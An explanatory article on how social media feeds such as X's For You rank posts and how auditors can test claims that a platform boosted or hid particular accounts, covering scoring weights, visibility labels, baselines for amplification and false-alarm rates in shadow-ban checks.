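# Auditing social media ranking algorithms: what evidence can show that a platform has boosted or silenced particular accounts

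## How a feed ranks posts and where an account can gain or lose reach

In *Can't Blame Jack Dorsey This Time*, an article on the conservative American site NewsBusters, Schneider (2025) accused the social network X of boosting Democrats in Congress and holding back Republicans. He blamed Elon Musk, who had bought the company, then called Twitter, nearly three years earlier.

A feed is the stream of posts that a person sees on opening an app such as X, TikTok, Instagram or Facebook. Early feeds mostly listed posts in order of time. Software now ranks the posts in most feeds. It picks a few dozen from a very large supply and shows first the ones it predicts the user will react to. Because the ranking runs on the company's own computers and differs for every user, outsiders cannot look up how the company treats a given account. Auditing a ranking system means testing from outside whether it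 has boosted or hidden an account, using evidence such as view counts, recorded feeds, leaked documents, published code, and records that courts and regulators can demand.

An account's reach is the number of people to whom a platform shows its posts, and outsiders usually estimate it from public view counts. *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, describes the accusation that Musk increased his own reach and that of accounts with similar views, while X restricted accounts with opposing views. When Twitter co-founder Jack Dorsey ran the company, before Musk bought it, many Republican and conservative users believed it was restricting their reach. Reach can rise or fall at several points in the system, for reasons ranging from a deliberate decision to a change in what readers want to reply to.

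### From candidate posts to a finished feed

X is a convenient example because it has published a description of the software behind For You, its default feed, though outsiders cannot confirm that the published code is the code X runs. According to X (2026), the process starts afresh each time a viewer requests a feed, first collecting candidates, which are posts that might be included.

Candidate posts come by two routes, and a post that neither route brings in is never scored. In-network posts come from accounts the viewer follows. A component called Thunder holds recent posts from all users in memory and supplies the ones from followed accounts. Out-of-network posts come from accounts the viewer does not follow, and a component called Phoenix finds them. Phoenix turns the viewer's history of likes, replies and shares into a list of numbers, turns every post into a list of the same kind,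 and picks the posts whose lists best match the viewer's. It measures the match by the dot product, which is the sum of the products of corresponding entries in the two lists. This search is the only way a new account with no followers can get into anybody's For You feed.

A first round of filters then removes duplicates, old posts, the viewer's own posts, posts the viewer has already seen, paywalled posts the viewer has not paid for, posts containing words the viewer has muted, and posts by authors the viewer has blocked or muted.

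For each post that remains, a neural network derived from xAI's Grok language model estimates how likely this viewer is to take each of fifteen actions. Most are favourable, such as liking, replying, reposting, lingering on the post or following its author. Four are not: pressing "not interested", muting the author, blocking the author and reporting the post. Every action has a weight, a number that X sets according to how much it values or dislikes that action. The system multiplies each probability by its weight and adds up the products:

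ranking score = sum over all actions of (weight of the action × probability that this viewer takes it)

The ranking score determines how high a post appears for a particular viewer. Blocks, mutes and reports have negative weights, so a post that seems likely to provoke them gets a lower score. X then lowers the scores of further posts by an author who already has a post among the candidates, so that no single person fills the feed, and adjusts the scores of out-of-network posts.

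Finally, the system sorts the posts by score and keeps the top ones. Another filter then removes deleted posts, spam, violence and gore. According to JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, X's August 2026 code selects 50 posts and shows 35. The other 15 are spares that replace posts removed at the last moment, so viewers see no gap when a post that scored high enough to be shown is removed.

The network scores each post independently of the other candidates, but the post's place in the feed also depends on their scores. On a day of big news, an account's posts may get their usual scores and still reach fewer people.

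### A worked score

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a platform counts only three actions and gives a like a weight of 1, a reply 10 and a repost 2. For one viewer and one post, the model puts the probability of a like at 0.10, of a reply at 0.02 and of a repost at 0.01. The score is

(1 × 0.10) + (10 × 0.02) + (2 × 0.01) = 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.02 = 0.32

Replies contribute well over half of the post's score, even though this viewer is five times as likely to like the post as to reply to it. The post ranks first because it scores higher than the two competing posts, which have scores of 0.30 and 0.20. Suppose the platform then multiplies the score of everything this author writes by 0.5.

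| Post | Score without the multiplier | Place | Score with it | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The author's post | 0.32 | 1st | 0.16 | 3rd |
| Rival A | 0.30 | 2nd | 0.30 | 1st |
| Rival B | 0.20 | 3rd | 0.20 | 2nd |

The ten-to-one ratio between a reply and a like is close to the one in X's published weights. Business Insider reporter Truman Dickerson went through those weights, and the trade site Social Media Today reported his findings. A reply is worth about 5 points, and a share in which the user copies the post's link is worth about 20, forty times the value of a like. Each weight multiplies the predicted probability that one viewer will take that action, so a post does not gain 5 points each time somebody replies. Other people's replies help only if they raise the predicted probability that the next viewer will reply too.

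How much a post loses from a lower place depends on how people read. In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan, Choi and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with 585 American adults who had used Reddit, a site of discussion forums. Participants saw screenshots of ten posts from Reddit's feed of popular posts and had two minutes to choose between one and three that they would like to read more about. The researchers rotated the posts through the ten positions, so each post appeared high for some people and low for others but kept the same neighbours. Moving a post from the top to places six to ten cut the odds of engagement with it by about 40%, and participants rarely gave position as a reason for their choice. Every participant had all ten posts to look at, but someone scrolling on a phone may stop after four or five and never see the rest.

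### Where the platform can treat an account differently

The bluntest tool is the score multiplier in the example. A company could apply one to a single named account or to a whole class of accounts. X's adjustment for out-of-network posts applies to every author the viewer does not follow. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, pointed out that Twitter's 2023 code contained a boost for paying subscribers, which Musk had already announced. With such a boost, two members of Congress with similar audiences could differ in reach because one paid and the other did not.

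Doubling a post's score does not double its reach, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us* points out about the 2023 code. A post only needs to outscore the weakest post that makes the feed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a post scores 0.32 for each of 1,000 viewers. The weakest post in the feed scores 0.10 for 600 of them and 0.20 for the other 400, so all 1,000 get the post. A multiplier of 0.5 lowers its score to 0.16, which is enough for the 600 but not for the 400, so halving the score cuts reach by 40%. A multiplier of 2 would add no viewers, since all 1,000 already get the post, but it would move the post higher in their feeds. With other cut-offs, the same halving could leave reach unchanged or remove nearly all of it.

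A visibility label is an internal mark on an account or post that makes the system show it less, or not at all, in some places. In August 2026 X began testing a tool that shows some users the labels on their own accounts and posts. Social Media Today's *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* (2026) quotes the company's description of them as labels that "might limit visibility". If a label takes effect in the filter that runs after sorting, it can keep a post out of every viewer's feed, even if the post's score would have put it first.

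Some restrictions affect only one part of the platform. A company can stop recommending an account's posts to people who don't follow it, leave the account out of search results, or rank its replies so low that few people see them. Followers may notice nothing, and the damage depends on where the account's readers come from. For example, two hypothetical accounts might each get 10,000 views a post, one drawing 7,000 of them from recommendations and the other 1,000. Exclusion from recommendations would leave the first with 3,000 views and the second with 9,000. An account that grew quickly by going viral is much more exposed than one with long-standing, loyal followers.

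Platforms can also restrict posts in particular countries. *X shares more insight into penalties impacting post reach* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that since September 2026 X's tool has shown users whether the company has withheld any of their posts after a legal demand, and in which country. A writer whose readers live mostly in that country could lose most of them because X obeyed a legal order, even if X had no objection to the writer.

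Staff can also promote posts by hand. An employee with the right access might add a post to the candidates for many viewers, or fix its place near the top regardless of the reactions the model predicts. From the outside, this promotion looks like ordinary success, because a post that spreads on its own also appears suddenly in the feeds of people who do not follow its author.

People often call all the treatments that reduce reach shadow bans. A shadow ban is a reduction in an account's visibility that the platform does not announce to the account's owner. *Great Disappearance Acts* (Friedmann, 2026), a law article, uses a narrower definition, in which the platform reduces visibility intentionally, and separates the de-ranking of content from the reduction of traffic. Intent matters a great deal in law, but it is awkward for an auditor to include in the definition, because lost visibility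 and a missing notice leave traces that an outsider can look for, and intent mostly does not. The wider definition is also unclear in some cases now that X lets some users download a list of their labels. If X labels an account without sending a message and the owner has to find the label in that file, people will disagree about whether X announced it.

### What the audience does to an account's reach

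Other users can also reduce an account's reach. When someone blocks or mutes an author on X, the first round of filters removes that author's posts from that person's feed only. Blocks, mutes and reports may also have a wider effect, because the model estimates the chance that each viewer will take one of these actions. If many people have done so to an author, it may predict the same for similar people who have never seen the account. VentureBeat's *X open sources its algorithm*, a piece of advice for businesses, warns that a tiny fraction of users could sink a post by reporting it. That is the outlet's interpretation of the January 2026 code, not a measurement, but the arithmetic shows how it could happen. In the invented example, if a report has a weight of −100 and the model estimates a 0.0016 chance (about one in 600) that this viewer will report the post, the score falls from 0.32 to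 0.16. The post then drops to third place, as it did with the multiplier.

If a few hundred people agree to report an account they dislike, they may be able to lower its reach without the company deciding to act against it. The owner could correctly suspect that somebody was holding the account back but wrongly blame the platform's staff. A platform can guard against such campaigns, for instance by discounting reports that arrive in a burst from connected accounts, but outsiders can't easily tell whether it does so or how well.

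Most of the audience's influence is less hostile than this. Suppose an author who used to post provocative questions turns to long announcements. People still like the posts but seldom answer, and the model's estimate for a reply drops from 0.02 to 0.004. The score becomes 0.10 + 0.04 + 0.02, which is 0.16 again. The score fell without any rule about this author, because the model bases its predictions on viewers' behavior, and that behavior changed. The drop can also lead to further drops, since a post in a lower place draws fewer reactions, as the Reddit experiment found, and the model may then predict fewer for the next post.

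Learned effects of this sort probably account for more of X's ranking than they once did. Musk has said that the feed has been "purely AI" since November 2025, according to Social Media Today, and X says it has removed every hand-made feature and most hand-written rules. "Purely AI" is too strong if it means that no rules remain, because people chose the weights, the lower scores for repeated authors, the out-of-network adjustment and the final visibility filter, which are all still in place.

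An account's reach can also change when a company changes a rule for everybody. In July 2026 Nikita Bier, X's head of product, announced a small change to show people's posts more often to their "mutuals", meaning followers whom they follow back. He wrote that the algorithm had been missing the data on mutuals, so friends turned up less in people's replies. Hutchinson (2026), in *X boosts the posts of users’ mutuals*, remarked that the feed seemed like it should always have done this. The change doesn't single out any account, but it helps some more than others. Someone who follows back most of their followers stands to gain, while a senator with a million followers who follows 200 people has at most 200 mutuals and may lose places in feeds to accounts with more.

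Changes to the weights can have the same uneven result. According to CSMaP, the 2023 code counted a reply as 27 reposts and a like as half a repost, so a reply was worth 54 likes. In the weights that Dickerson read, a reply is worth about ten likes. The two ratios are not strictly comparable because Twitter's system and its successor differ, but a shift in that direction would hurt accounts that rely on starting arguments and help those whose readers tend to like posts without replying. Knight First Amendment Institute researchers noted that platforms adjust their weights frequently, and that Twitter had already revised its published file once soon after releasing it. If one party's politicians draw more replies than the other's, a change in the weight of a reply will affect the two parties' reach differently, even if no rule refers to politics.

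### What a view count measures

Hardly any of this process is visible from outside the platform. The public usually sees only a view count under the post, which is a running total of the times the platform registered the post as appearing on someone's screen. Each platform sets its own rules for what it registers. The count can exceed the number of people who saw the post, since one reader who opens it on a phone and later on a laptop may add two views. It also doesn't show whether anyone read the post. Researchers use view counts to estimate reach because they are public and generally rise when more people see a post. They are a reasonable substitute for many purposes but a poor one for some.

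The total also combines views from different sources. A reader may have found the post in For You, in a feed of followed accounts, through search, on the author's own page or through a link in a newspaper article. If a platform removes an account from recommendations in the same week that a newspaper prints a story about it, the lost and gained views may roughly cancel, and the owner sees little change. Conversely, a post that got many links last month and none this month will show a steep fall in views even if the feed treats its author no differently.

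A view count shows how many times a post appeared, but not how many followers were online at the time, how often the post was among the candidates for a feed, or how often it narrowly missed being shown. Whether 5,000 views is good or bad for an account depends on its baseline, which is the reach it would be expected to have without the suspected treatment. No platform shows this baseline next to the view count, so an auditor has to estimate it.

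Ranking scores would settle many of these doubts, but a post has a separate score for each viewer, and that score can change between visits as the viewer likes and skips other things. Calculating it requires the viewer's private history, the trained model and any labels or multipliers that apply, all of which are on the company's servers. Someone who records their own feed can see the order of the posts, but not how close the posts' scores were or whether a filter removed a post that would otherwise have come first.

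## Turning an accusation into a testable claim

When Schneider accused X of political bias, he was making several claims at once. Accusations like his usually combine four, and an auditor has to test them separately:

1. The account's reach differs from what one would expect.
2. The platform's ranking caused the difference, rather than the audience or the author's own posting.
3. The cause singles out this account, rather than a type of content that the account happens to post.
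4. Someone at the platform decided it.

Ranking here covers everything the software does to build a feed, from collecting candidate posts to applying the last filter. A screenshot of falling view counts is evidence only for the first claim.

### A difference in reach

"X is silencing Senator Smith" is too vague to test, but it can be narrowed to a testable claim such as "Senator Smith's posts reached fewer American users per day in March than in the six months before." *Making Amplification Measurable* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2023) lists what a measure has to specify: the content, the baseline, the thing counted, a way of separating the algorithm's effect from users' behaviour, and the period. It recommends counting impressions, the number of times a post appeared to somebody, rather than likes or shares. Users have little control over which posts appear in their feeds, whereas a like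 depends on the user as well as the platform.

Reach also swings widely when the platform hasn't changed how it treats an account. Arvind Narayanan's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023) cites a study of TikTok in which the top 20% of an account's videos got 76% of its views. An account's most viewed video was on average 64 times as popular as its median one. An account with a hit in February and none in March can therefore lose most of its monthly views while the platform treats it as before. A gap supports the claim that reach differs if it is wider than the account's usual swings and lasts over many posts. The claim fails if gaps of the same size appear in months when nobody suspected anything.

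### Ranking as the cause

Suppose the senator's reach did halve in March. She may have posted half as often, some of her followers may have left for another app, or a newspaper that used to embed her posts may have stopped. To blame ranking, an auditor needs to know how many people would have seen the posts under a different ranking, with everything else the same.

Random assignment comes closest to testing whether ranking has reduced a senator's reach. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Ktena and colleagues, 2021) drew on an experiment in which Twitter kept a random 1% of its users on a chronological feed. If the senator's reach falls among users of the ranked feed but holds steady among users of the chronological one, ranking is the likely cause. If it falls equally in both, changes in her posting or her followers' habits are a better explanation. The comparison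 would miss a visibility label that hides posts in both feeds, because her reach would fall in both.

The size of a drop in reach is a poor measure of how severely the platform acted. Narayanan simulated a post spreading through a network of users who reshare some of what they see. Making each user 10% less likely to see the post barely changed its reach, but a 20% cut reduced its reach tenfold, because the post no longer spread beyond the author's immediate network.

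Even if ranking caused the fall in the senator's reach, the platform may be treating the senator the same as anyone else. Any author whose readers stopped replying could lose reach in the same way.

### One account or a type of content

To find out whether the platform singled out the senator, an auditor compares her account with others that post similar things. If the platform lowered the score of every post with an outside link, a senator who posts mostly links will lose reach along with thousands of other people, and the claim that she was singled out fails. The claim gains support if accounts with the same habits and similar audiences kept their reach, or if her account carries a visibility label and theirs do not.

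Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025), in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, show how much this step can change a conclusion. They reused data Milli and colleagues had collected in February 2023 for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. For each of 806 American Twitter users, the data included posts from the ranked and chronological feeds at the same moment. Right-leaning accounts gained exposure in the ranked feed among both Democrats and Republicans.

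Efstratiou and colleagues then ran a regression on 2,667 accounts. A regression estimates how an outcome varies with one factor while holding others constant. Their factors included how much of an account's content stirred up conflict, its type of verification, its number of followers, and whether Musk had replied to it or reposted it. With these held constant, right-leaning accounts had no advantage over neutral ones. Accounts that posted agitating content gained, as did accounts Musk had interacted with, and both traits were more common on the right. Left-leaning accounts still did worse than neutral ones, so the other factors did not explain the whole political gap.

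Whether this clears the platform depends on how Musk's attention relates to the ranking. He had interacted with 99 of the right-leaning accounts and 28 of the left-leaning ones, whereas an even spread would have given about 48 and 55. His replies may have brought accounts readers, whose reactions the model then learned from. But if staff had tuned the ranking to favour accounts that Musk liked, holding his attention constant would remove the alleged favouritism from the results. The regression cannot separate these explanations, and Efstratiou and colleagues say that their findings are not necessarily causal.

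### A decision by someone at the platform

A platform can single out an account without anyone deciding to, for example when a spam filter mislabels it or other users organise a campaign of reports against it. Showing that somebody decided requires evidence such as a message, an access log, testimony, or the record of a code change with a name and a date. Platformer's 2023 article *Yes, Elon Musk created a special system* drew on documents and interviews with insiders to report that Musk ordered major changes to the algorithm after his Super Bowl post did worse than President Biden's. Records showing that an automatic filter applied a label, with no employee involved, would count against a claim that somebody decided. Outsiders seldom have either kind of evidence.

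Proof of a decision does not establish the other claims. An employee might order a demotion too mild to change the account's reach. Staff may also mark an account for reasons other than boosting or demoting it. The code Twitter published in 2023 labelled posts by Musk and by lists of prominent Democrats and Republicans. CSMaP interpreted the party labels as a way to check whether new features affected the two sides equally, which is a decision to measure the accounts and not necessarily to boost them.

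### Choosing a baseline

Researchers who study ranking often use as their baseline a chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts with the newest first. Dividing an account's reach in the ranked feed by its reach in the chronological feed gives the amplification ratio:

amplification ratio = share of ranked-feed users who see the account's posts ÷ share of chronological-feed users who see them

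A ratio of 1 means equal reach. Huszár and colleagues report the ratio as a percentage above or below equal reach, so 1.8 becomes 80%. They counted a user as having seen a post once half of it had been on the screen for half a second.

Kristian Lum and Tomo Lazovich count impressions instead of people in *The Myth of the Algorithm* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023), and this choice can reverse a result. In the feeds that Efstratiou and colleagues studied, the ranked feed showed neutral accounts to more people than the chronological feed did, but showed them fewer times in total.

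For a worked example with invented numbers, give 1,000 users a chronological feed and another 1,000 the ranked feed. On one day 50 of the chronological-feed users see Senator Smith's posts, and 90 of the ranked-feed users do:

(90 ÷ 1,000) ÷ (50 ÷ 1,000) = 1.8

By this baseline, ranking boosts her. Now suppose that similar accounts, such as other senators with about as many followers, have an average ratio of 2.0. Relative to theirs, her ratio is 1.8 ÷ 2.0 = 0.9, so by this second baseline ranking holds her back. Both results are correct, and the platform can cite the 1.8 while her supporters cite the 0.9.

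With 1,000 users in each group, a 95% confidence interval, which is a range of true values that fit the sample reasonably well, runs from about 1.3 to 2.5. The interval excludes 1, so the gain over the chronological feed is probably real, but it includes 2.0, so the shortfall against other senators may be due to chance. Even a real gap of 10% would be unremarkable, because Huszár and colleagues found that amplification of individual politicians ranged from below 0% to as much as 400%.

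Similar accounts make a useful baseline because comparing against them removes the effect of anything that influences them all, such as a slow month for news. The comparison is still affected by differences the auditor failed to match, such as one senator posting videos and another links, or one having followers who log in every day. It also won't reveal a restriction on the whole group, because each member will look normal beside the others.

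An accuser can choose among several more baselines. The next figures are also invented, and they describe the same senator on the same day.

| Baseline | Expected from it | Observed | Observed ÷ expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her own past | 75 of 1,000 users a day last autumn | 90 of 1,000 | 1.2 |
| Her follower count | 120 of 1,000 users follow her | 90 of 1,000 | 0.75 |
| Her share of all posts published | 1 in 10,000 posts | 1 in 2,000 views | 5 |
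| Her account on another platform | 60 of 1,000 users there | 90 of 1,000 | 1.5 |

Comparing an account with its own past keeps the author the same and, over a short period, most of the audience. But it cannot separate the suspected treatment from everything else that changed, including the news, the author's habits and any rule the company changed for all users. The result also depends heavily on the starting date. An owner who starts counting from a viral week will find a fall, while one who starts after the platform has already restricted the account may find nothing.

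Follower counts are easy to look up, but they include inactive and fake accounts. They also matter less on platforms that rely on recommendations. Narayanan notes that in a purely algorithmic feed, the number of subscribers would not affect how a post performs. No major platform's feed is purely algorithmic, though TikTok's comes close.

Using an account's share of all posts published as the baseline assumes that every post should get the same number of views. But the top 1% of authors on Twitter receive 80% of the views, according to Narayanan, so nearly any well-known account will look boosted by this baseline, including one that the platform is restricting.

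Comparing one author's accounts on two platforms controls for content if the author posts the same things on both. The audiences and the rules for counting a view still differ, and the comparison platform may be the one treating the account unusually.

Some platforms have no obvious chronological baseline. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2022), in *What Will “Amplification” Mean in Court?*, point out that a chronological list of every new YouTube video would be essentially useless. They suggest using a standard textbook algorithm or an earlier version of the platform's own algorithm as the baseline instead. An outsider would generally need the company's help to run either.

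### Is a chronological feed neutral?

The case for the chronological feed is that users pick the accounts in it and a simple rule, the same for every author, sets the order. Some lawmakers seem to have reasoned similarly. The proposed Protecting Americans from Dangerous Algorithms Act would have made platforms answerable for some of what their algorithms promote, but exempted chronological ordering. Lum and Lazovich take the exemption as a strong hint about what its drafters considered neutral.

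Stray and colleagues object that a chronological feed rewards accounts for posting often. Suppose that followers open the app once a day, at random times, and read only the posts from the last hour. An author who posts every hour reaches all of their followers, while one who posts once a day reaches one in 24. If a ranked feed then shows each author to half of their followers, the hourly poster's ratio of ranked to chronological reach is 0.5 ÷ 1, or 0.5, and the daily poster's is 0.5 ÷ (1/24), or 12. An auditor would report that the ranked feed suppresses the first author and boosts the second twelvefold, even though it gives both the same reach among their followers.

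Lum and Lazovich question the assumption that users' follow lists are independent of the platform. If a platform's recommendations have steered people towards certain accounts for years, those accounts now have more followers, so they do well in the chronological feed too. The researchers simulated 100 identical accounts, with a ranking that favoured a few of them. At each step, users saw some posts and followed each author they saw with a probability of 5%. After 50 steps, the researchers measured amplification against a chronological feed. They found none when the favouritism had stayed constant throughout. If the earlier ranking had been unbiased, they would have found that strongly favoured accounts got about four times as many impressions as in a chronological feed. When the ranking had favoured the accounts heavily in the past and favoured them only slightly now, they appeared to be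 at a disadvantage.

The simulation is deliberately simple, as Lum and Lazovich say. Real people choose whom to follow and have different tastes, so the fourfold figure is not an estimate for any real platform. But the simulation does show that a ratio of 1 cannot rule out long-standing favouritism. A chronological baseline can show whether ranking adds to the reach that Senator Smith's current followers give her, but not whether the platform helped her get those followers.

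Another difficulty is that people adapt to their feeds. In his US Senate testimony, *Algorithmic transparency and assessing effects of algorithmic ranking*, Eckles (2021) gave the example of a relative who posts constantly about politics you dislike. A ranked feed might show you a few of those posts and more about family and fishing. A chronological feed would show you all of them until you unfollowed the relative and saw none. Comparing the two feeds at one moment would suggest that ranking hides opposing views, though over a year it might show you more of them. Politicians also tailor their posting to the ranked feed and would change it if the ranking went away. Eckles, an MIT professor who disclosed that he was a consultant to Twitter, said such responses might erase or reverse the main results of experiments like Twitter's.

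These objections are sound, but they weaken some uses of the chronological feed more than others. A single ratio of 1.8 is hard to interpret because it may partly reflect how often the senator posts and how she gained her followers. A change in the ratio is easier to interpret. If she posts ten times a day all spring and her followers stay much the same, both influences affect her ratio equally in March and April, so a sudden fall from 1.8 to 0.9 needs another explanation. Stray and colleagues think that no baseline is universally correct and that researchers would learn more by comparing several.

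### Amplification and what users want

Other critics doubt that the word "amplification" has a definite meaning. Any feed with limited space shows some posts at the expense of others, and Narayanan writes in *What is algorithmic amplification and why should we care?* that recommendation algorithms "inevitably amplify some speech and suppress others". If amplifying a post only means showing it, every platform amplifies everything it shows, and the accusation is true but uninformative. Stray and colleagues reviewed how people used the term and found this meaning and two others: greater reach than under some alternative system, and showing users things they did not ask for. They concluded that the term was too ambiguous to put into law.

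Even when amplification is measured against a stated baseline, it is hard to separate from users' tastes. An account may rank low because users tend to skip it. Efstratiou and colleagues credit this argument to several writers, including Sol Messing, a former Twitter employee who wrote the CSMaP article on the 2023 code. In that article, Messing also writes that the code, the trained models and the data combine into a system that is "effectively different for everyone".

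In *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023) tried to explain a conflict in research on YouTube. Automated accounts that blindly followed its recommendations were shown increasingly extreme videos, but records of real users suggested that recommendations were not the main route to such videos.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues simulated 600 users choosing among 600 items on five topics, from far left to far right. Only a small part of the audience valued the extreme topics highly. The software suggested 20 items at a time, based on what similar users had consumed. When users picked at random, as an automated account might, the share of far-right suggestions for those who had started with one far-right item rose from about 13% to 17% in 20 steps. When users picked according to their preferences, they never consumed more extreme material than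 they would have chosen unaided from the whole catalogue. The researchers therefore propose to call a topic amplified only if people consume more of it than they would choose unaided. For example, if a quarter of what someone would choose unaided is left-wing but half of what they consume is left-wing, the system amplifies left-wing content for that person.

The simulation used a single set of parameters, and the researchers compare it to an existence proof because it shows one way the two findings could both be true. It gives good reason to distrust audits in which nobody behaves like a real user. It gives much less reason to think that ranking merely reflects users' wishes, because a company decides which reactions count and by how much. Narayanan says Facebook once gave a reshare 30 times the weight of a like, then cut that to 1.5 times in 2020. Such a change alters what people see even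 if their tastes stay the same. He also argues that the signals favour quick reactions over considered ones, so someone who lingers on an angry video and later regrets it still prompts the system to show more. The survey by Milli and colleagues supports him. In Efstratiou and colleagues' summary, the ranked feed held more emotional posts and more posts hostile to the other political side, and users did not necessarily say they preferred them.

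Researchers can also hold behaviour fixed in an experiment. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, ran 1,120 accounts on X under the control of AI agents. Accounts in each group shared one written personality, and so one way of reacting to posts, but differed in the age, gender or location that X could see. The researchers could then attribute systematic differences between the feeds to X's response to those details. The method works less well for testing how a platform treats authors, since nobody can create a duplicate of Senator Smith's account with the same posts and audience.

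Even if the argument from preferences is right in her case, ranking has reduced her reach if the same kinds of users see her posts less in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. The argument does weaken the claim that X singled her out, because the model may be ranking her posts as it would those of any author whose posts people skip. To apply Horta Ribeiro and colleagues' definition, an auditor would also have to find out how much users value her posts, for example by asking them, as Milli and colleagues did.

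## Checking one account for hidden restrictions

Account holders who suspect a restriction can first look for their account as a stranger would, which is free and takes a few minutes. They can then read the platform's status page, demand reasons under European Union law, and request the personal data the company holds. A reporter can run the first check on any public account but needs the owner's help with the others.

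### Searching from a second account

*Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (Ibrahim and Girmay, 2026) cites a representative American survey that Gabriel Nicholas published in 2022. Users most often diagnosed their own shadow ban from a drop in engagement (44%), which can have many other causes. The next most common method was checking their visibility from a second account (42%).

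The second account should not follow the first, and neither should have blocked or muted the other. A browser with nobody logged in also works where the platform lets visitors search. The tester then looks in three places:

1. Suggestions: type the start of the account's name into the search box, then after an @ sign in a draft post, and see whether the platform offers the account.
2. Search results: paste a distinctive sentence from a recent post into the search box, with any filter for sensitive content switched off.
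3. Replies: open a conversation in which the account has replied and look for the reply, including among those the platform has folded away.

The tester should run the same searches for two or three similar accounts that nobody suspects are restricted, note the time and the country, and repeat everything a day later. The comparison accounts matter because posts go missing for many ordinary reasons. X's help page *About specific instances when a post’s reach may be limited* mentions blocks and mutes, a safe-search setting that removes possibly sensitive posts, software that collapses low-quality replies, constant experiments, and technical faults. Marketing Dive also quotes X as saying that a capacity limit keeps it from showing every reply when a post has many. If the comparison accounts' replies are missing from the same conversation, the suspected account's missing reply is not evidence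 that the platform singled it out.

If several unrelated people look for the account on more than one day and cannot find it where they do find the comparison accounts, that is good evidence of a restriction on search or suggestions. Leerssen (2024), in *The DSA’s first shadow banning case*, considers removal from search relatively easy to demonstrate because anyone can check with a targeted query. The result does not show why the platform acted or how many readers the account lost.

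If the testers find the account, they have ruled out a restriction only in the parts of the platform they searched, at that hour and from that country. In *Demoted, but not labelled*, the blogger onyxdigital found fields in X's August 2026 code that can limit a label to certain countries or viewers, though he could not tell how X uses them.

This check also misses exclusion from recommendations, because most authors are absent from any one stranger's For You feed whether or not the platform restricts them. Leerssen expects people who suspect this less visible kind of demotion to have trouble proving it in a private lawsuit.

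### How common restrictions were on Twitter

Le Merrer, Morgan and Trédan (2021) tested about 2.5 million Twitter profiles from outside the platform, one by one. Ibrahim and Girmay conclude from this study that much of the public evidence for shadow bans does not hold up under careful definition and measurement. But Twitter had blamed such restrictions on bugs, and Le Merrer and colleagues judged that explanation statistically unlikely.

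Jaidka, Mukerjee and Lelkes (2023) used a smaller sample and chose it more carefully. They divided American accounts into groups, drew about 25,000 at random from across those groups, and tested each account repeatedly. Repeated tests matter because a restriction may last only a few days. They found that shadow bans were rare and concentrated among accounts that behaved like bots.

Both scans could count only restrictions visible from outside the platform. They were also done before X replaced Twitter's ranking software, so they can't show how common restrictions are on X today. But if restrictions are still rare among ordinary accounts, most accounts that fail an imperfect check will not actually be restricted.

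### Why a failed check is often a false alarm

Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of accounts have a restriction. A check catches 90% of those accounts and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Run on 10,000 accounts, it gives these results:

| | Restriction | No restriction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check flags the account | 180 | 490 | 670 |
| Check clears the account | 20 | 9,310 | 9,330 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

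Only 180 of the 670 flagged accounts, or about 27%, have a restriction. The check wrongly flags about 5% of unrestricted accounts, but there are so many of them that the wrong flags outnumber the correct ones. A clear result is more reliable, since 20 of the 9,330 cleared accounts, or about 0.2%, have a restriction.

The 27% depends heavily on how common restrictions are among accounts like the one being tested. For a long-standing account that behaves nothing like a bot, the assumed rate of 2% may be too high. At 0.5%, the check would flag 45 accounts with a restriction and about 498 without one, so only 8% of its flags would be right. If the owner has a separate reason to expect a restriction, such as an email from the company about a recent post, the rate to use is higher. If one in five accounts in that position has a restriction, 82% of the flags would be right.

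Repeating the check helps if its mistakes are independent of each other. A second round on the 670 flagged accounts would flag 162 with a restriction and about 25 without one, raising the share of correct flags to 87%. But if a filter caused the first false alarm and is still on, the second round will repeat the mistake. If every false alarm repeats, the share stays at about a quarter. The second tester should therefore be a different person on a different device.

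Comparison accounts help expose false alarms. If they cut the share of unrestricted accounts that are wrongly flagged from 5% to 0.5%, a single round would flag 180 accounts with a restriction and 49 without, so 79% of the flags would be correct.

### What a status page can show

Some platforms let owners see part of the company's own record on their account. Instagram's Account Status page shows whether an account or its posts have broken the company's recommendation guidelines, which makes them ineligible for the Explore page and for recommendations to people who don't follow the account. LSE's *Instagram’s account status tools criticised as opaque, ineffective and discriminatory* describes a survey of 100 pole-dancing creators by researcher Carolina Are. Many said the tools gave them little meaningful transparency or recourse. Instagram had apologised to pole dancers in 2019 for hiding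 posts under their most-used hashtags, so these creators had more reason than most to distrust it. The survey is good evidence of how the tools fail people who run into restrictions, but it doesn't show how often the tools are wrong.

Musk promised a similar page for Twitter that would show users whether the company had shadow-banned them, why, and how to appeal. The company previewed such a notice nine months later, in September 2023, according to Morris (2023), *Twitter/X previews what ‘shadowbans’ will look like*.

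Twitter long defined shadow banning more narrowly than its critics did. According to Engadget's *X previews its 'shadowban' alerts*, the company for years used the term only for deliberately hiding posts from everyone except their author. It called removal from search or recommendations "visibility filtering", so it could truthfully deny shadow-banning an account that it had removed from search. An account owner who writes to a platform should therefore ask about search, suggestions, replies and recommendations by name.

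### X's Under the Hood report

X's Under the Hood tool shows account owners their visibility labels. X first opened it to a random group of accounts in August 2026. By November, free and paying users could use it if their account was at least a year old and had published ten posts in the previous month, according to popculturenews' *X now lets users see which posts were shadowbanned* (2026).

A Japanese web developer published the contents of one of these reports in Roboin Blog's *I tried X's official shadowban checker, "Under the hood"* (2026). The report was a JSON file, a text format that people can read with some effort. It covered July 2026, when the account published 383 posts. Two of them (0.52%) had the label SPAM_HIGH_RECALL, which according to X meant that its automated systems had detected possible spam. X said it hid these posts from recommendations to non-followers. The report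 listed no labels on the account itself.

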